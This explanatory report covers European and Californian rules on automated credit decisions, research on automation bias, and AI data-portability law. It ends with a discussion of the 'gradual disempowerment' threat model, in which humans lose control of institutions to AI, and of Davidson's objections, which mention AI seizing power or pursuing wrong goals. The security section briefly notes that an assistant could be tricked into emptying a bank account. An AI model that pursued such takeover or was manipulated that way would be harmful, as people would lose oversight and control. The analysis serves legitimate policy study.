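None of this entitles anyone to a loan. Even after the ruling, a borrower may have to persuade both SCHUFA and the lender, because a SCHUFA employee can correct a wrong entry but can't lend money, and a loan officer can't recalculate the score. The law was also slow for OQ, who complained in October 2018 and waited until December 2023 for the CJEU's answer. SCHUFA told the court that it had already deleted the disputed score.

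### The €10 phone contract

It is hard to contest a decision if you don't know what went wrong. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer-law blog, her score was good.

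According to IDPC, Malta's data protection authority, an Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by failing to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The decision was final, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce it, and her challenge led to the CJEU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025).

The judges held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data (quoted by the German privacy blog datenschutz-notizen). The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a copy of the formula isn't enough. The judges suggested that an agency might tell people how far different data would have changed the result. It could say, for example, that a customer scored 54 against the operator's minimum of 60 but would have scored 71 without an unpaid bill from March, so the customer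 would know which entry to check.

Agencies can still object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. They then have to give the information to an authority or court, which weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). This is better for the customer than SCHUFA's flat refusal, but it could add months to a dispute over a phone contract.

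### European rules in December 2026

Article 22 remains in force as originally written, but the EU is negotiating changes. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording the article as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The digital rights group EDRi (2026) objected that the new wording would turn a ban with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions.

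National governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, also wanted to keep the prohibition, according to the Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). But their June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would make the contract exception easier to use. Under the draft, an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. Borrowers could no longer argue, as they can now, that a bank with loan officers doesn't need to automate its refusals, though they could still ask for a human afterwards.

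The governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament expected to settle its position in February, so the final wording is still open.

The EU's AI Act adds rules for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that assess creditworthiness, job applicants or claims for benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against deferring to them and override them. Article 26 requires organisations using the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Both articles were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the rules for such systems to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported. The amending regulation, available on the EU's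 legal database EUR-Lex, did not change the wording of either article.

Some people will wait longer. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists an August 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities, which matters most for older systems already in use. Private companies' older systems are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly after the rules take effect, so a bank could keep using an old scoring system for years without being subject to them.

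Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of how a high-risk system contributed to a decision that harmed them. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that a human made with the system's help. The current text of Holistic AI's *Article 113* doesn't postpone Article 86, so the right seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027, so a company could argue that nobody can use the right before then. For now, a refused borrower has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

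### California's opt-out

California completed regulations in September 2025 that let people opt out of automated decisions about matters such as loans, housing, education, jobs and health care. Businesses that already make such decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. An opt-out lets people refuse more fully than a review does, because they can use it before the software has decided anything.

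Exceptions limit the right to opt out. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a human with the authority to overturn the decision. It also doesn't have to offer one for some hiring tools, provided that they work for their purpose and don't discriminate unlawfully. The rules apply only when software replaces or nearly replaces human judgment. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

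A Californian in OQ's position might gain little from the new rules, because the state exempts much of the data that banks and credit agencies handle under federal law. But federal law would have been more useful to OQ than a landmark ruling after five years, because it requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit and generally gives credit agencies 30 days to investigate an entry that a consumer disputes.

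### How often reviewers catch a mistake

Human review protects people only if the reviewer notices when the software is wrong. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants for 16 occupations. Some saw recommendations from a simulated AI system that favoured applicants of a particular race. The researchers matched the CVs for quality and indicated race through names and group memberships.

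Without AI, or with unbiased AI, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they went along with it up to 90 per cent of the time. Recruiters who had to answer for their choices might be more careful than these study volunteers. But because the applicants were equally good, no single recommendation looked wrong, and recruiters reviewing one application at a time could easily miss the same pattern.

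Experts also struggle when there is a right answer to find. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), showed 27 radiologists breast scans with a rating that supposedly came from AI. In 12 of the 40 test cases, the rating was deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 per cent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right but only 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82 to 46 per cent. Scans differ from loan files, but a loan officer who sees the score before the file is in a similar position.

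Until 2019, Poland's job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change a profile but did so in fewer than one case in 100. Researchers and campaigners attributed this to lack of time, fear of supervisors and trust in the computer. Nobody knows how many profiles were wrong, so the low rate doesn't prove that clerks failed to correct mistakes, but a short questionnaire is unlikely to have placed 99 per cent of people correctly.

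Staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for doubting the score. A reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it has much less basis for doubting it.

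### When the human is worse

Overriding the software more often doesn't necessarily improve decisions. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American bail judges who could depart from an algorithm's recommendation about releasing defendants before trial. When they did, 90 per cent of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent outperformed it.

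People can also be more prejudiced than software. *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, by Howell, Kuchler and colleagues, examined emergency loans to American businesses during the pandemic and found that small banks made a larger share of these loans to Black-owned businesses after automating their lending. An applicant whom loan officers tend to distrust may therefore be better off with an automated decision.

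This is a strong argument against having humans decide every case, but a weaker one against a right to contest, because the person who complains often knows something that isn't in the software's data. Bail judges overrode the algorithm on their own initiative, whereas a borrower who can show that an unpaid bill belongs to someone else with the same name gives the reviewer new evidence.

Human review can also become so slow that few people use it. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims a week, and two reviewers can each handle 70 cases a week. They keep up if 14 per cent of claimants ask for a review. If 20 per cent ask, the backlog grows by 60 cases a week. After ten weeks it reaches 600, and a new request has to wait more than four weeks. If some claimants then give up on asking for reviews, the office could cite the falling demand as evidence that claimants are satisfied with the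 software.

### Making refusal usable

A review that depends on people asking for it will miss most mistakes. Suppose a lender wrongly refuses 500 people a year, and one in ten of them asks for a review. If reviewers catch 46 per cent of the errors, the same rate at which the most experienced radiologists were right, they correct 23 decisions and the other 477 stand. But if one outdated file caused 200 of the errors, a single successful complaint could lead to all 200 being corrected, provided the lender repairs the file and rechecks everyone it affected. Lenders should therefore treat a successful complaint as a possible sign of a wider fault.

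The refusal should include the main reasons and instructions for reaching a reviewer, since many people don't know they can ask for a review. The reviewer needs enough time and the authority to change the result. They should read the applicant's evidence before seeing the score, which might reduce the score's influence on their judgment. Reviewers also need regular practice in deciding cases unaided.

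An organisation can test its reviewers by adding some deliberately wrong recommendations to practice cases and counting how many they catch. The share of real reviews that change the outcome is a poorer measure, because a low share could mean either that the software is accurate or that the reviewers approve everything.

How much delay people can bear depends on what they have lost. Someone who was denied a €10 phone contract can probably wait two weeks for a reply from an employee who can correct the entry. A claimant who needs a benefit to pay rent can't wait that long, so if software stops the payments, the agency should keep paying until a person has reviewed the case.

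## European rules on portability and interoperability

The GDPR gives people a right to take their data with them when they leave a company, and the EU has since passed two more laws that make leaving easier. The Data Act (2023) covers switching between cloud providers. The Digital Markets Act, or DMA (2022), requires the largest platforms to let users export their data and to let rival services connect. Legislators drafted most of these rules before chatbots had long memories, so it is often unclear how they apply to AI.

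### The right to take personal data

Under Article 20 of the GDPR, people can get a structured, machine-readable copy of the personal data they provided to a company. They can pass it to another company themselves or, where technically feasible, ask the first company to send it directly. The right applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. The company normally has one month to respond, or three for complex requests, and usually can't charge.

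In 2017, the EU's data protection authorities published guidelines that interpret "provided" data broadly. The term includes data that a service observes, such as a search history or the heart rate from a fitness tracker, but not data that the service infers, such as a credit score.

Suppose the freelance editor's chatbot has stored two notes: "allergic to peanuts", which the editor typed, and "loses confidence when criticised", which the chatbot inferred. Article 20 covers the first note but probably not the second. The editor can still get a copy of both through the GDPR's separate right of access, which covers opinions about a person as well as facts. The company doesn't have to supply that copy in a format another service can import, but this matters less now than when the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016, because a rival chatbot can read almost any text.

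It is less clear whether Article 20 of the GDPR covers the chatbot's replies, because the user prompted them but didn't write them. ChatGPT and Claude let users export both sides of the conversation, which is more than Article 20 clearly guarantees.

Article 20 helps companies much less. The hotel-booking team's code and its instructions to agents are mostly not personal data. The right also doesn't cover a fine-tuned model, which is a model someone has trained further on their own examples. A person could ask for examples they had provided about themselves, but not for the parameters produced by the training. The GDPR doesn't require companies to make their systems compatible either.

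### Notice and charges under the Data Act

The booking team would get more help from the Data Act, whose rules on switching providers have applied since 12 September 2025. They cover "data processing services", the EU's term for cloud computing, including software that runs on a provider's servers. An AI model that businesses use over the internet probably qualifies if it runs on shared computing power that customers can scale up or down. A consumer's chatbot subscription may qualify too, since the law doesn't limit "customer" to companies.

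A provider can require at most two months' notice. It then has 30 days to complete the switch, or up to seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Afterwards the customer has at least 30 days to retrieve data. If the booking team gave notice on 1 February 2027, it could expect to finish switching by the end of April. These periods don't help customers whose provider drops them, as OpenAI did with Cursor.

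Until 12 January 2027, providers may charge for switching, including for transferring data out, but only what it costs them. From that date they may not charge for it at all. The saving could be small for AI users. In the earlier example, moving the booking team's work cost $34,000, mostly in labour. If the old provider had added a $600 transfer fee, abolishing it would have saved less than 2 per cent of the total. The ban also doesn't cover penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early, which could easily exceed the transfer fee.

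Customers can take their "exportable data", which includes their inputs, outputs and related metadata, but not the provider's intellectual property or trade secrets. Prompts, agents' answers and readable logs should therefore be portable, but a provider would probably argue that encrypted reasoning is not. The team could take an open-weight model it had fine-tuned on rented computers. If it had fine-tuned a provider's proprietary model, it could take its training examples but would have to train another model on them.

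The rules are stricter for rented computing than for software. Providers of rented computing must take reasonable steps to help the customer get comparable results from the same kind of service elsewhere. Software providers must offer open interfaces and export the data in a common format, but nobody has to ensure that the customer's new agents work as well as the old ones. Services built mostly for a single customer are exempt from several duties, including the ban on switching charges. This exemption might cover expensive bespoke agent systems, which would be among the hardest to leave.

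The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would add further exemptions for contracts signed by 12 September 2025. Providers of customised services and smaller providers would be exempt from most of the switching rules, but not from the ban on switching charges. The package is still under negotiation, so the current rules apply.

### No AI assistant is a gatekeeper service yet

The DMA's portability duty is stronger than Article 20's. It requires free, continuous, real-time access to data that users provided or generated through their activity, so a user could keep a second assistant up to date instead of making one large export. It applies only to services the Commission has designated as a gatekeeper company's "core platform services". Mondaq counted seven gatekeepers and 23 such services in spring 2026.

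No AI assistant appears to have been designated under the DMA by December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) lists Search, Android and Chrome among Google's designated services, but not Gemini. Tech Policy Press reported that the Commission decided in its April 2026 review of the DMA not to add generative AI to the kinds of service the law covers. The Commission argued that broad changes would be premature after two years of enforcement.

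The Commission could still fit an AI assistant into an existing category. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, names search engines, web browsers and virtual assistants as possibilities. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against corporate concentration, wants the Commission to designate dominant AI assistants as virtual assistants immediately. The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. This definition fits an agent that books taxis more closely than it fits a chatbot that only answers questions.

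On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law from the DMA. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties, which include risk assessments, independent audits and transparency reports. None of these would help a user move to Claude. But ChatGPT has 159.1 million search users in the EU, more than three times the 45 million at which the DMA presumes a service is an important gateway, so size would hardly be an obstacle to designation under the DMA.

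| What a user wants to move | GDPR Article 20 | DMA, if the assistant were designated | Data Act, if the service counts as cloud computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts and saved facts | What the user wrote, perhaps not the replies | Probably, with continuous access | Probably both sides of the conversation |
| Inferred profile | No, but the right of access applies | Doubtful | Doubtful, since it may reveal a trade secret |
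| Fine-tuned model | At most, personal examples the user provided | Probably only the examples | The examples, and the model if the customer has an independent right to use it |
| Agent workflows | Personal instructions only | Probably the user's instructions and activity | Probably instructions, settings and readable logs |

*How the rules would probably apply. Courts have not settled most of these points.*

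### Rival assistants on Android phones

The DMA already affects AI through Android, because it requires Google to give other developers free and effective access to the operating system features that its own services use. On 16 July 2026 the Commission set out how this applies to AI assistants. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, about 60 per cent of European mobile users have Android devices, and many key features were available almost exclusively to Gemini.

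The decision covers 11 features. Users will be able to start a rival assistant by voice, even when the screen is off, or by holding down the home button. If the user agrees, the assistant will be able to see what is on the screen, search data that apps store on the phone and carry out tasks in other apps. For example, it could open a shopping list in the background and order each item from a supermarket. Google can't reserve these features for the phone's default assistant, and it must make any function it adds for its own services available to rivals at the same time.

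Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of this work, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. Simultaneous listening would make multi-homing much easier, since a person could ask one assistant for directions and another for a translation without changing any settings.

None of this transfers Gemini's memory, but a new assistant that can read the user's calendar and messages could recover some of the same information from them, such as the date of a dentist appointment.

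A second decision lets providers of chatbots with search functions buy anonymised Google Search data, starting in January 2027. Better search would make rival chatbots more useful and give people more reason to switch, but it wouldn't make switching easier.

Google has appealed both decisions to the EU's General Court, citing privacy and security, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Google also says Android is already open to other services, as Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported. The decisions stay in force during the appeal unless a judge suspends them, so Google has to keep preparing for the deadlines.

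### Rival chatbots on WhatsApp

WhatsApp users could previously message ChatGPT and other assistants the same way they message businesses such as airlines. On 15 October 2025, WhatsApp's owner, Meta, changed the terms of the interface that connects businesses to the app, banning general-purpose assistants other than its own Meta AI. The ban took effect for existing services on 15 January 2026.

The DMA requires WhatsApp to connect with rival messaging services, which don't include chatbots. The Commission instead opened an investigation in December 2025 under the EU's long-standing rule against abusing a dominant position. In March 2026, Meta readmitted rival chatbots to WhatsApp for a fee. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) describes the fee as equivalent in practice to Meta's earlier ban on them. Teresa Ribera, the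 commissioner in charge of competition, called the fee economically unsustainable for competitors but gave no further details (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

On 9 June, before the investigation had ended, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days. Under the current rules, it had used this emergency power only once before, in 2019. In *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, Ribera (2026) said the order would last until June 2029 at the latest, and that without it the market "could have tipped" before the Commission finished its work.

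ChatGPT was back on WhatsApp by mid-July. *ChatGPT WhatsApp'a Geri Döndü* (Hasırcıoğlu, 2026) attributes its return to the Commission's decision. People in the European Economic Area can message it without installing an app or opening an account, according to PCWPlus' *Visszatért a ChatGPT a WhatsAppra Magyarországon is*. The order therefore makes it easy to try a rival, but someone who has used Meta AI for a year still has to move their history by other means.

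Meta appealed in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm that represents it. In 2001 the president of the General Court suspended an order of this kind, which required the data company IMS Health to license its sales-data system to competitors. The main investigation of Meta continues and has no deadline.

The outcome may depend on how necessary WhatsApp is to rival assistants. Courts have traditionally made dominant companies share their facilities only when competitors can't do without them. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users outside WhatsApp, which helps Meta's case. But in a 2025 case about Google's Android Auto, the Court of Justice relaxed this test for platforms designed for other companies to use. The Commission similarly describes WhatsApp's interface as infrastructure built for third parties and previously open to them. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants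 published by EU Commission* reported that the Commission's full decision, published in October, rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressures justified excluding them. Small start-ups without a well-known app probably need WhatsApp more than OpenAI does.

### What happened with phone numbers and bank accounts

It is too early to tell whether these rules help people leave AI services, but older portability rules have a longer record. American toll-free numbers became portable in May 1993. Viard compared AT&T's and MCI's prices before and after the change and found that they cut prices most on large contracts.

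Minjung Park's *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011) found a similar pattern in American mobile phone plans around November 2003, when customers in large cities gained the right to keep their numbers when changing carriers. Within seven months, the average price of plans with the fewest minutes had fallen by $0.19 a month, or about 1 per cent. Plans with a medium number of minutes fell by $3.64, or 5 per cent, and those with the most by $10.29, or 7 per cent. Mobile prices might have fallen anyway, but that alone wouldn't explain why heavy users gained most. They had probably given their numbers to more people, so losing a number would have been more inconvenient for them.

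British banks made switching easier still. Since September 2013 the Current Account Switch Service has moved a customer's balance, direct debits and standing orders to a new bank within seven working days. It also redirects payments sent to the old account for at least three years, and the banks refund any charges or lost interest if something goes wrong. Roughly a million accounts a year have moved this way. Yet in 2016 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that only about 3 per cent of personal customers changed bank each year, although the average customer could save £92 a year by switching.

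If switching takes two hours and a customer values an hour at £15, switching costs £30, which the saving covers within four months. Most people stayed anyway. Some may have liked their bank, but the regulator found that customers had trouble comparing accounts, especially those with overdrafts. Removing the work of switching doesn't help people who don't know what they would gain, and AI assistants are even harder to compare than overdrafts.

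### Why an assistant is harder to move than a phone number

A phone number works the same way with every carrier. When someone dials it, the network checks a shared record of which carrier now serves that number and sends the call there. If the customer switches carriers, callers don't have to do anything or even know about it. The old carrier can no longer use the number, and the number works regardless of how well the new carrier understands the customer.

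A bank account moves less completely. The payments move to the new account, but the old statements don't appear in the new bank's app. The new bank also decides for itself whether to offer an overdraft, so a customer who hasn't missed a payment in 20 years may have to prove it again.

Only a small part of what a user builds up with an assistant transfers as cleanly as a phone number. The freelance editor can move transcripts and preferences, but another model may interpret them differently. If told that the editor likes "light edits", ChatGPT might change three words on a page, while a rival might change thirty. Some of what the editor has learned about ChatGPT's quirks also won't apply to another assistant. Unlike a phone number, a memory stays with the old company until the user deletes it.

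Agents are more like bank accounts because they act through connections to other services. A service like the banks' redirection service could pass an old agent's scheduled tasks to a new one and report any that failed. Open agent protocols make such a service easier to build, but none of the three laws requires one. The new agent would still need its own access keys.

### Objections to compulsory access

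Making data easy to export can also make it easy to steal. In 2019 the security researchers James Pavur and Casey Knerr tested the GDPR's right of access by having Pavur pose as Knerr and ask more than 150 organisations for her data. Of the 83 that held some, about a quarter sent it without properly checking who was asking. Criminals similarly exploit phone number portability, moving victims' numbers to their own phones to intercept security codes from banks. A chatbot's memory could be more useful to a blackmailer than either kind of data, and it may contain secrets about the user's friends, who never agreed to have them stored.

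Companies can reduce the risk of a thief exporting a user's chats by checking identity again before an export, notifying the user and waiting a day before releasing the file. A thief with access to an account can already read the chats, so the export mainly makes the theft faster. A standing connection to another service is more dangerous because it keeps leaking data until someone notices, and the DMA's duty of continuous access would make such connections more common.

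Siddiqui (2026) reported in *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features* that Google warns of a security catastrophe if outside apps get deep access to Android. The concern is serious because an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps could be tricked into emptying a bank account. Gemini carries the same kind of risk, though Google can inspect its own product. The Commission's answer is certification. For the five most sensitive features, including operating other apps, Google may admit only assistants that meet published security standards, and independent bodies as well as Google will certify them. Each assessment must take no more than four weeks. Users must also consent, but many people tap "allow" without reading, so certification is the more important safeguard.

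Compliance costs more per user for small companies. If a good export tool costs €300,000 a year to maintain, a service with 30 million users pays one cent per user, while one with 30,000 users pays €10. The DMA largely avoids this problem by applying only to very large companies. The Data Act applies much more widely, so the Commission wants to reduce the obligations on smaller providers, but that would weaken their customers' rights. It might be better to give small companies a free, standard export tool than to excuse them from exporting.

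Companies may also invest less if they have to share the results. When Google's own services get a new function of any of the 11 features, Google will have to open it to rivals immediately. Meta complained that OpenAI and other very large companies could use "the paid-for WhatsApp Business product for free". In Chen and colleagues' model of AI memory, portability without compensation can leave users with less reason to keep a memory accurate.

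The argument about investment is weakest for WhatsApp, because Meta built the interface and opened it to assistants on the same terms the Commission restored. It is stronger for Android, where Google may have developed some features to distinguish Gemini from its rivals. Even there, better assistants from other companies make Android phones more attractive, which earns Google money. Switching costs can also fund low introductory prices, as in the two-period model, so making it easier to leave might raise the price of a subscription's first year. Customers could still be better off, because they would judge an assistant on its regular price.

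Portability may benefit even people who never switch, which is a reply to critics who point out that few people use it, as the British bank figures suggest. Mobile prices fell on plans that anyone could buy, so a customer who stayed with the same carrier could pay less because the carrier was trying to keep others from leaving. This protection is weaker when a company can tell who is likely to leave and offer discounts only to them. AI companies know a lot about their users, so relying on a few switchers to protect everyone else would be risky.

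The European Commission (2026) reported in April that more people were choosing alternative browsers and search engines as defaults and that new app stores and messaging apps had appeared. This is encouraging, but the Commission was assessing a law it enforces itself, after only two years, and none of these products has to learn about its user over time.

### Human skills and doing without AI

Most of these rights help a user reach another digital service. The Data Act also lets customers move from a cloud provider to their own servers, but software still does the work. The Android decision lets people choose which assistant they use, but it doesn't ensure that a bank or a doctor's surgery will keep a telephone line staffed by people.

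From January 2027, a company that replaced its call-centre staff with AI could cancel under the Data Act with two months' notice, pay no switching charges and keep every recorded conversation. The recordings would help new employees see which problems customers have and which answers worked. But if hiring and training those employees takes six months, exporting the data instantly would not shorten that time.

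## Gradual disempowerment: when a whole society depends on AI

A company that replaced its call-centre staff with AI might be able to hire people again in six months but be unable to afford them. If every competitor uses AI and charges less, returning to human staff would drive customers away. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that pressures like this, acting on companies, governments and culture at once, could lead people to lose control of their own institutions even if no AI system tries to seize power. A version of the paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICML as *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

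### Why institutions serve people

The argument starts from the observation that modern economies and governments give people much, but far from all, of what they want. People bring this about partly on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But institutions also need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences, so they have to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate control and is easy to miss because nobody has seen a society without it.

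"Gradual Disempowerment" notes that consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the United States economy, and that pay for work stayed near 60 per cent of the economy for over a century. Companies therefore sell mostly to people who earn most of their money by working. Governments built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse orders.

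Culture has depended on people too, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, gave the careers organisation 80,000 Hours the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect that he said rejected violence and sex, and that has died out.

Duvenaud's remark that "life can only get so bad when you're needed" is too hopeful as a general rule. North Korea's government needs its people's work and treats them terribly. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (2017), which sets out the game by Clark and the Golders, explains how a government can depend on its citizens and still ignore them if they have no way to leave.

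### From helping workers to replacing them

Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to work that machines couldn't do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete for that work too. Economists usually object that there will always be some work for people at some wage, because even workers who are worse at everything can usefully do the tasks where their disadvantage is smallest. Duvenaud accepts the principle but thinks employing people could become more trouble than it is worth, and points out that companies don't want to hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour.

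Companies that hold back from replacing workers with AI are at a disadvantage against competitors that don't. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while training a person takes years. Employers also owe payroll taxes and safety protections for human workers, but have few similar obligations for AI. Once students and companies expect AI to take over an occupation, they have less reason to invest in training people for it, which makes those people easier to replace.

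People might not feel the danger at first. In a simplified projection in the paper, wages rise while AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it can do them all. Wages may rise at first because the remaining human work becomes more valuable as everything around it gets cheaper.

Elected governments could rein in the companies, and public opinion could rein in governments, but companies can also influence both. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing people could do the same to win rules that let them replace more people, and so grow richer. A government that wants to compete with other countries has its own reasons to allow this.

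In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but have little say in where the economy or the government is heading. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs, and humanity might die out.

### A state that lives on AI profits

If wages disappear, the government could replace them by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues see a danger in this, because the state would no longer need its citizens' money and would instead be supplying it. They compare such a state to *rentier states*, whose governments rely largely on revenue from oil or similar sources and so need less from their people.

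Some invented figures show how the bargaining changes. A country has 10 million adults, and its government plans to save $4 billion by cutting public services. A tenth of the adults threaten to stop working and withhold their taxes for a year unless the government drops the plan.

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue from people's work and spending | $80 billion | $10 billion |
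| Annual revenue from company profits, including AI | $20 billion | $190 billion |
| Revenue lost if a tenth of adults withhold taxes | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss as a share of all revenue | 8% | 0.5% |
| Saving from the cut | $4 billion | $4 billion |

*Illustrative figures.*

Before automation, a government that cared only about money would drop the cut, because the protest would cost it twice what the cut saves. After automation, it would make the cut, even though the citizens are just as angry and well organised. In terms of the game by Clark and the Golders, the value of the citizens' loyalty falls from twice the amount the government took from them to a quarter of that amount.

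Emigration loses even more of its power to put pressure on the government. Suppose the government now pays every adult $12,000 a year. If a million adults leave, it loses $1 billion in taxes but saves $12 billion in payments, which leaves it $11 billion better off.

Duvenaud also expects politics to become harsher. If most people's only income is a state payment, they can get ahead only by campaigning for a larger payment to their own group. Governments would then have a reason to curb activism, and in this example they could do so without serious harm to themselves.

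The comparison with oil states needs some care. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) describes most people in countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty, which is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman. The richer Gulf monarchies better illustrate the milder outcome, in which people live well but have little political power.

Clark and the Golders also argue that oil money mainly stops democracies from emerging and need not destroy existing ones. Norway, Canada, Britain and the United States had strong democratic institutions before the oil money arrived, and kept them. That is a good reason to doubt that AI revenue would quickly end an established democracy. But those four governments still needed their people to work, pay taxes and serve in the armed forces.

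### When leaving no longer hurts

ChatGPT users who can't easily switch and Pentagon offices with workflows built on Claude are stuck because they need the provider. In gradual disempowerment, people lose power because institutions stop needing *them*. Both can happen to the same person. A clerk may no longer be able to work without AI, and if the employer can manage without the clerk, it also has less reason to consider what the clerk wants.

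Strikes, tax revolts and mass emigration all work by withholding something. In May 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, giving East Germans a realistic way out for the first time since 1961. According to Clark and the Golders, people who had seemed loyal then filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government's decision to open the Wall revealed that it had depended on their support. If machines had run the factories and policed the streets, the government could have let the protesters leave and ignored those who stayed.

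Luis Medina's example of the water price offers some hope, because people who cannot leave may find it easier to organise. Millions of people living on the same state payment would share a grievance, but they would still need something the government is afraid to lose. Their votes would be enough, as long as elections decide who governs, and so would the obedience of police officers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would remove the check that police provide, and that governments could then find it easier to ignore votes.

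Some of the lost leverage would pass to whoever the government came to depend on. In the example above, companies supply $190 billion of the government's $200 billion. Clark and the Golders suggest that Washington rescued the banks faster than the carmakers in 2008 partly because the banks could more credibly threaten to leave. A data centre is hard to move once it is built, but its owner can build the next one in another country.

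### Why one company or country can't leave alone

Suppose ten insurers compete for the same customers. Handling a claim costs $50 with human staff and $30 with AI, and customers would pay at most $5 extra to deal with a person. Each insurer may be free to cancel its AI contract at a month's notice, but one that did so alone would have to charge about $20 more per claim and would lose nearly all its customers. If all ten gave up AI together, prices would rise, but none of them would lose customers to another.

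A government could solve this problem within its borders by making one rule for all ten, but competing countries have no government above them to do the same. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries hold back, the most powerful economies could end up being those whose people have the least control.

A competitive market in AI wouldn't make it easier for the insurers to go back to human staff. If they could choose among ten AI providers and move all their data and agents in an afternoon, which is more than any portability law now promises, no provider could mistreat them for long. But going back to human staff might become even harder. If competition cut the cost of an AI-handled claim from $30 to $10, using people would cost $40 more per claim instead of $20 more.

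### Who would own the machines?

Tom Davidson, who has studied how AI could help a small group seize power, raises some of the most detailed objections. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that losing wages is different from losing wealth. People own the companies, so if AI systems earn no wages, the income from the AI systems' work goes to human shareholders. Trustworthy AI could invest that money for them. Even if AI systems did earn and keep money, governments could tax it at more than 50% and give the revenue to people.

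In a reply under Davidson's essay, a commenter who appears to be Kulveit argues that ownership and taxation both depend on the state to enforce them, so the state would have to protect people's income just when it needed them less. The commenter adds that formal ownership doesn't guarantee control, giving the example of Britain, which still collects taxes in the name of a king who has little say in how they are spent.

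Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power gradually and quietly. Charles I was executed after a civil war, and James II was deposed. This weakens the analogy considerably, because although the British monarchy shows that a ruler can keep formal power while losing real power, it doesn't show that this can happen without a fight.

A stronger reply in the same discussion is that someone who loses their savings today can usually go on working, but if nobody is hiring, a single theft, crash or confiscation could ruin a person who lives on investments.

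Davidson also doubts that the people in charge would lose control. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and their leaders have strong reasons to protect themselves and could ask truthful AI systems what was likely to happen. If AI reliably did what people wanted, Davidson guesses that a future in which *all* humans lose power is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals.

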